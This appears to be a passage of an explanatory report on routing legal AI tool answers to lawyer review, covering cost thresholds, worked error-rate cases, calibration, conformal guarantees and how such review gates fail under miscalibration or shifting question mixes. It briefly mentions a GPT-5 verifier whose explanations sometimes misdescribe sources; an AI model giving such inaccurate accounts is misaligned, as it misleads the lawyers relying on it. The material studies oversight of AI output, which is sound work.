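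False alarms may also lead lawyers to dismiss correct flags. In a study of primary care clinicians in the United States, Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that the likelihood of a clinician accepting an automated reminder in a patient's record fell by 30% with each additional reminder during the same visit. The study was observational, so busy or complicated visits may explain some of the drop. Still, if only one citation flag in eight is right, as estimated earlier for GPT-5, a lawyer who has dismissed seven false flags might well dismiss the eighth without opening the source.

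Explanations can make people more likely to accept AI advice whether or not it is right. Bansal and colleagues found this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), where they gave people AI advice on several tasks, including questions from the US law school admission test. A verifier's explanation could have the same effect, even when it misdescribes the source, as GPT-5's sometimes did.

Gaikwad and colleagues cite research that found explanations reduce over-reliance mainly when they make an answer easier to check. For the landlord's draft, showing the lawyer "three times the amount withheld" from the answer next to "twice the amount withheld" from section 14 would be more useful than a paragraph about why the penalty seems doubtful.

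## Choosing how much to escalate

Reviews cost money and lawyers miss some errors, so a provider has to decide which answers are worth a lawyer's time. Coverage is the share of answers that the tool releases without human review. Escalation load is the share it sends to a person. The two add up to 100% if the tool never refuses to answer. The residual error rate is the share of delivered answers that are still wrong after all checks and reviews.

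An error rate is hard to interpret without coverage, the share of questions answered. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had eleven models assess their own knowledge before answering 817 general multiple-choice questions, and abstain if they were unsure. The models answered 87.6% of the questions, and wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions to 8.9%. Abstaining on the same number of questions at random would have lowered that figure to about 11.5%, because the models would have answered fewer questions. Among the questions they answered, the error rate fell only to 10.3%. Şenol classed about 69% of the abstentions as lost value.

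### When a review is worth its cost

Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, determines when an automatic classifier should decline to decide. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the usual version, in which a correct decision has a penalty of 0, a wrong one has a penalty of 1 and declining has a fixed penalty $c$. The classifier should decline whenever the probability of an error is greater than $c$.

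In a legal tool, declining means sending the answer to a lawyer, who may also miss the error. Let $p$ be the probability that the answer is faulty, $m$ the cost of delivering a faulty answer, $r$ the cost of a review and $e$ the share of errors that reviewers miss. Releasing the answer costs $pm$ on average. Reviewing it costs $r$, plus $pem$ for the errors that get past the reviewer. The tool should therefore escalate when $r+pem<pm$, which gives

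$$p>\frac{r}{(1-e)\,m}$$

Here $p$ applies to the whole answer, so it is higher than the probability for any single claim. The cost $m$ is an average, because many errors do no harm while a wrong filing deadline can lose a case.

Suppose a review costs $150 and reviewers miss 20% of errors. If an error in an internal note costs $500 on average, a review is worthwhile only when the note has more than a 37.5% chance of being wrong. For advice where an error costs $10,000, the threshold drops to 1.9%. If an error costs less than $187.50, a review is never worthwhile. This matches the general condition in the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) that declining must cost less than a mistake.

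Reviewers can also turn a sound answer into a wrong one. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, allow for mistakes in both directions when they calculate the cost of a review. If reviewers spoil a share $f$ of the sound answers they see, the rule becomes

$$p>\frac{r/m+f}{1-e+f}$$

If reviewers spoil 1% of sound answers, the threshold for the $10,000 advice rises from 1.9% to 3.1%. The threshold can't fall below about 1.2%, however costly an error is, because below that level reviewers would introduce more errors than they removed.

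### A worked case of 1,000 answers

Suppose a tool drafts 1,000 answers a day and 200 of them are faulty, a rate within the range Magesh and colleagues found for commercial tools. The verifier flags 85% of the faulty answers and 15% of the sound ones. It sends 170 faulty and 120 sound answers to lawyers and releases the other 710, of which 30 are faulty. The lawyers correct 136 of the 170 faulty answers and miss 34. If they never introduce errors into sound answers, users receive 64 faulty answers.

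| Policy | Answers reviewed | Cost of review | Faulty answers delivered | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | $0 | 200 | 20.0% |
| Review flagged answers | 290 | $43,500 | 64 | 6.4% |
| Review everything | 1,000 | $150,000 | 40 | 4.0% |

Reviewing the other 710 answers costs $106,500 and removes 24 more errors, or about $4,440 per error, so full review is cheaper once an error costs more than that. The rule gives the same figure, because 4.2% of the released answers are faulty and $187.50 divided by 4.2% is about $4,440. Reviewing the flagged answers is worthwhile once an error costs more than about $320, so the gate is the cheapest policy when an error costs between about $320 and $4,440.

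Lawyers remove one error for every two flagged answers they read, but only one for every 30 unflagged answers. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the same pattern in Chow's original analysis, where each further refusal removes less error than the one before.

After review, 34 of the 290 flagged answers (11.7%) still contain an error, compared with 4.2% of those released automatically. A "reviewed by a lawyer" label would wrongly lead users to think the reviewed answers are more reliable.

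### Different error rates and too few reviewers

The same verifier and reviewers give very different results when the drafting model is better or worse.

| Faulty drafts per 1,000 | Sent to review | Flags that are right | Faulty answers delivered | Full review is cheaper if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 164 | 10% | 6 | $52,250 |
| 200 | 290 | 59% | 64 | $4,440 |
| 400 | 430 | 79% | 128 | $1,780 |

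With only 20 faulty drafts, lawyers still review 164 answers, and nine of every ten flags are false alarms. Reviewing even the flagged answers is then worthwhile only if an error costs more than about $1,800. The visual search experiments suggest that reviewers may also miss more than 20% of errors when errors are this rare. A provider that upgrades its drafting model should therefore measure the verifier and the reviewers again instead of keeping the old settings.

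The number of lawyers also limits how many answers can be escalated. If a review takes half an hour and a lawyer reviews for six hours a day, each lawyer can handle 12 answers. With 24 lawyers, two of the 290 answers flagged each day would go unreviewed, so the backlog would keep growing. Singh and colleagues treat review as a queue, which is stable only if answers arrive more slowly than reviewers can finish them. Reviewing every answer, flagged or not, would take 84 lawyers.

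Suppose the provider can pay for only 200 reviews a day and randomly chooses which of the 290 flagged answers to review. If it releases the other 90 unreviewed, users receive about 106 faulty answers. If it withholds them, users receive about 53, but 90 people get no answer, including 37 whose drafts were sound.

The lawyers could also work faster and review all 290. If this raised their miss rate from 20% to 40%, users would receive 98 faulty answers, which is worse than reviewing 200 carefully and withholding the rest. Reviewing every answer, flagged or not, would also let more errors through than carefully reviewing only the flagged ones if the extra work pushed the miss rate above 32%. Singh and colleagues warn that fatigue is likely to raise reviewers' error rates, although their cost model keeps those rates constant.

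When reviewers are short of time, they should start with the answers that have the highest probability of an error multiplied by the harm it would cause. Singh and colleagues suggest relaxing the threshold to fit the reviewers' capacity. That keeps the queue short but lets more errors through, so the provider should record each change and recalculate the residual error rate.

### Whether the verifier's probabilities are right

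Chow assumed that the system has the true probabilities. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), later researchers found that his rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. A verifier is calibrated if about 5% of the answers it rates as having a 5% chance of error are faulty. Calibration errors matter most when the stakes are high. With the 1.9% threshold, a verifier that estimates a 1% chance of error when the true chance is 4% would release answers that a lawyer should see.

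Calibration can fail when errors are more or less common in use than in the data used to build the score. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 read the facts of 200 European Court of Human Rights cases and estimate the probability that the court had found a violation. On average, Claude's estimates were off by about 16 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by about 21.

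Saka then used formulas for weighing evidence to combine the models' scores for each paragraph of a case, and the gap grew to 46 points for both models. The main formula started from the training data's 90% violation rate, but the court had found a violation in only half of the 200 cases. In one case, the formula treated a paragraph that Claude had scored at 70% as evidence against a violation because 70% was below the starting rate.

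A legal verifier could fail in the same way. Three-quarters of the claims in Demir and Canbaz's benchmark are faulty, so a score tuned on that mix would probably overstate the risk in ordinary drafts. Recalibrating the score on a random sample of the tool's own answers, labeled by lawyers, would correct this.

If the provider only needs a cutoff, the score just has to rank risky answers above safe ones, even if it isn't a true probability. The provider can then count the errors on each side of a possible cutoff.

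### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal methods turn that count into a statistical guarantee. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, describe a common procedure:

1. Collect labeled answers that played no part in building the system.
2. For each possible cutoff, count the answers it would release and the errors among them.
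3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate.
4. Choose the loosest cutoff whose bound is within the limit.

Suppose the error limit is 5% and the provider wants 95% confidence. A cutoff passes if it releases 59 labeled answers with no errors, or 93 with one error. The verifier in the 1,000-answer case releases answers with a 4.2% error rate. This is so close to the limit that the provider would probably need about 2,000 labeled releases to certify it.

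Researchers use the name "conformal risk control" for more than one kind of guarantee. The original method keeps the average loss within the limit over many repetitions of the whole process, including the choice of calibration data, but one particular cutoff can still exceed the limit. Salem and colleagues use a stronger guarantee, under which 95% of calibration samples should produce a cutoff that meets the limit.

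The loosest cutoff that passes may not be safe. As the cutoff loosens, the error rate among released answers rises with each wrong answer added and falls with each right one, so a lucky run of right answers can make a bad cutoff look acceptable. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, constructed an example in which one published method of this kind misses its target. Their alternative starts from a cutoff that separate data have shown to be safe and loosens it only by a limited amount.

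A provider also has to state what the percentage is a percentage of. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) distinguishes the total risk across released cases from the risk per released case. In the 1,000-answer case, the 30 faulty releases are 3% of all questions but 4.2% of released answers. A provider promising "under 4%" would therefore keep its promise only if the percentage were of all questions.

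Neither figure includes the 34 errors that the lawyers missed. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) applies its guarantee only to accepted cases and leaves the others to a fallback such as human review. A guarantee for the gate therefore doesn't limit the residual error rate of the whole service.

### When the courts, languages or questions change

The guarantee holds only if future questions resemble a random draw from the same pool as the calibration questions. A new court brings different precedents and perhaps citation formats that the parser can't read. A new language can weaken both the retriever and the verifier. New types of question can produce errors that the calibration data didn't contain, such as false claims that a contract doesn't address a point.

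A change in the mix of familiar questions can break the guarantee, even if the software stays the same. Suppose 3% of released answers about federal law are faulty, compared with 12% of those about state law. If 90% of the questions are about federal law, the overall rate is 3.9%, which is within a 5% limit. If more state court lawyers start using the tool and half the questions are about state law, the rate rises to 7.5%.

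Salem and colleagues tested this effect with small models on science exam questions. When they changed the mix of groups, the ordinary method exceeded its 10% error limit in up to 47% of trials. Even with an unchanged mix, it exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of trials, when it should have done so in at most 5%. They attribute this to the small calibration set, but the search for the loosest cutoff and chance variation in the test data may also have contributed.

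Their remedy is a separate cutoff for each group, with a stricter test because there are several groups to certify. This eliminated the violations for two of the three models when the mix was unchanged, but the models answered far fewer questions. Qwen3-4B, for example, answered 48% instead of 85%. A legal provider would face the same trade-off and also need enough labeled answers from every court and language.

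Rare cases are a particular problem. Singh and colleagues tested conformal methods on 15 datasets on subjects such as credit and machine failure. With an overall target of 90%, the ordinary method included the correct label for only 30.5% of rare cases on average. Setting a separate threshold for each class raised this to 92.2%, but it also raised the share of cases sent to review from 12.5% to 38.3%. In a legal tool, the rare cases are usually the faulty answers, so a verifier could meet a 90% average target and still miss most of them.

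### A test on human rights cases

Saka also tested a conformal method on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The system predicted the court's decision from the facts, accepted its most reliable predictions and sent the rest to a person. This task differs from verifying a legal answer because there was no draft to compare with sources.

With a 95% accuracy target, the tuned system accepted 14% of cases, and 96.8% of those predictions were right. It sent the other 86% of cases to review, including 96.3% of those it would have gotten wrong. Picking the same number of cases at random would have caught 86% of the errors. The court had found a violation in 89.8% of the cases, so a program that always predicted a violation would have been right that often without any review.

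The guarantee failed for cases without a violation, where it mattered most. The error rate for these cases exceeded its limit in 46% of the random splits of the data. There were only about 100 such cases, or 50 in each half, and even with no errors in 50 cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 5.8%.

Claude and GPT-5.5 scored only the smaller set of 200 cases, so the results for the 1,000 cases appear to come from a simple model based on word frequencies. On the smaller set, Saka concludes that the evidence formulas made the language models safer, because more of their errors went to review. But the published percentages suggest that the formulas caught more errors because they sent more cases to review, and that the predictions they accepted were less reliable. Claude by itself decided 51% of the cases without review and was wrong on about 14% of those. With the formulas, it decided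 22% and was wrong on about 22% of those.

Saka, who works at JudicialMind, proposes a rule for choosing between release and review that is the one above with perfect reviewers.

### Equal accuracy, different amounts of review

Two equally accurate systems can need different amounts of human help if one is better at indicating which of its answers are wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a clinical audit. Sixteen AI systems read patient records and answered questions such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system also stated its confidence, and the researchers calculated what would happen if cases with confidence below a cutoff went to a clinician.

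If $c$ is the coverage, $a$ the accuracy of the accepted answers and $a_h$ the share of escalated cases that end with a correct answer, the accuracy of the whole service is

$$R=c\,a+(1-c)\,a_h$$

The researchers chose each cutoff on 375 cases, aiming 5 points above the 76% accuracy target, and then tested it on another 375. A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its accuracy reached the target. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without help, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review.

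| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share reviewed if reviewers are right 90% of the time | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Share reviewed if reviewers are right 80% of the time | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| Share reviewed if reviewers are always right | 27.2% | 25.6% |
| Share reviewed if the audit must also have no serious process defect | 46.9% | 41.6% |

Sonnet's confidence was a better indicator of whether an answer was correct than GPT-5.4's. It was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% for random guessing.

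The 90% reviewer accuracy is an assumption, since no clinicians reviewed the escalated cases. The gap between the two systems is less than two points if reviewers are perfect, but 27 points if they are right 80% of the time. With the cutoffs chosen assuming 90% accuracy, reviewers would have to be right at least 80.5% of the time for GPT-5.4 to qualify, but only 67.7% for Sonnet.

The main analysis also uses the same reviewer accuracy for every cutoff, although Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that the escalated cases may be harder than average. The 1,000-answer case shows that reviewer accuracy would change even if reviewers' skill did not. The lawyers always miss 20% of errors, yet 88% of the flagged answers are right after review, compared with 96% of all answers if the lawyers review everything, because a larger share of the flagged answers were wrong to begin with. A provider should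 therefore measure reviewers' accuracy on the answers its gate escalates.

GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of cases to review and reached an estimated 76.2%, but it did not qualify because its lower bound was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, and the only cutoff that met the target in the first 375 cases sent every case to review. A legal verifier that returns only "pass" or "fail" is even more limited, because the provider has no cutoff to adjust.

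### Sampling the answers nobody reviewed

A provider can't count the errors its verifier misses unless someone looks for them. Lawyers have the same problem in electronic discovery, where a program sorts the documents for a lawsuit and discards those that seem irrelevant. They use an elusion test, which means reading a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones the program missed. A provider can likewise check a random sample of the answers it released without review to estimate how many contain errors.

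Suppose lawyers check 300 randomly chosen released answers and find no errors. If 1% of all released answers were faulty, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones would be $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 1%. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the sample size.

The bound assumes that the lawyers checking the sample catch every error. If they miss 20% of errors, the bound rises to about 1.2%. The provider can estimate their miss rate by planting known errors in the sample. The lawyers should not see the verifier's verdicts.

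A sample of 300 answers that the invented tool released over a month would contain about 13 faulty ones, and lawyers who miss 20% of these would find about ten. After correcting for the misses, the 95% range for the error rate would be roughly 2% to 7.5%. The cost per error at which full review becomes cheaper could then be anywhere from about $2,500 to $9,300. If errors cost the provider's customers $5,000 on average, a sample of 300 is too small to show whether full review is cheaper.

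The provider also needs a separate sample of the answers that lawyers reviewed, because they contain more than half of the delivered errors in the 1,000-answer case. New courts and languages need their own samples. If only 30 of the 300 answers concern a new court and all 30 are sound, the upper bound on that court's error rate is still 9.5%.

The provider should fix the sample size in advance and report every result. If 1% of the tool's answers are faulty and the provider draws a new sample of 300 each month, it has a 45% chance of getting at least one sample with no faulty answers within a year. Publishing only that sample would make the tool look safer than it is.
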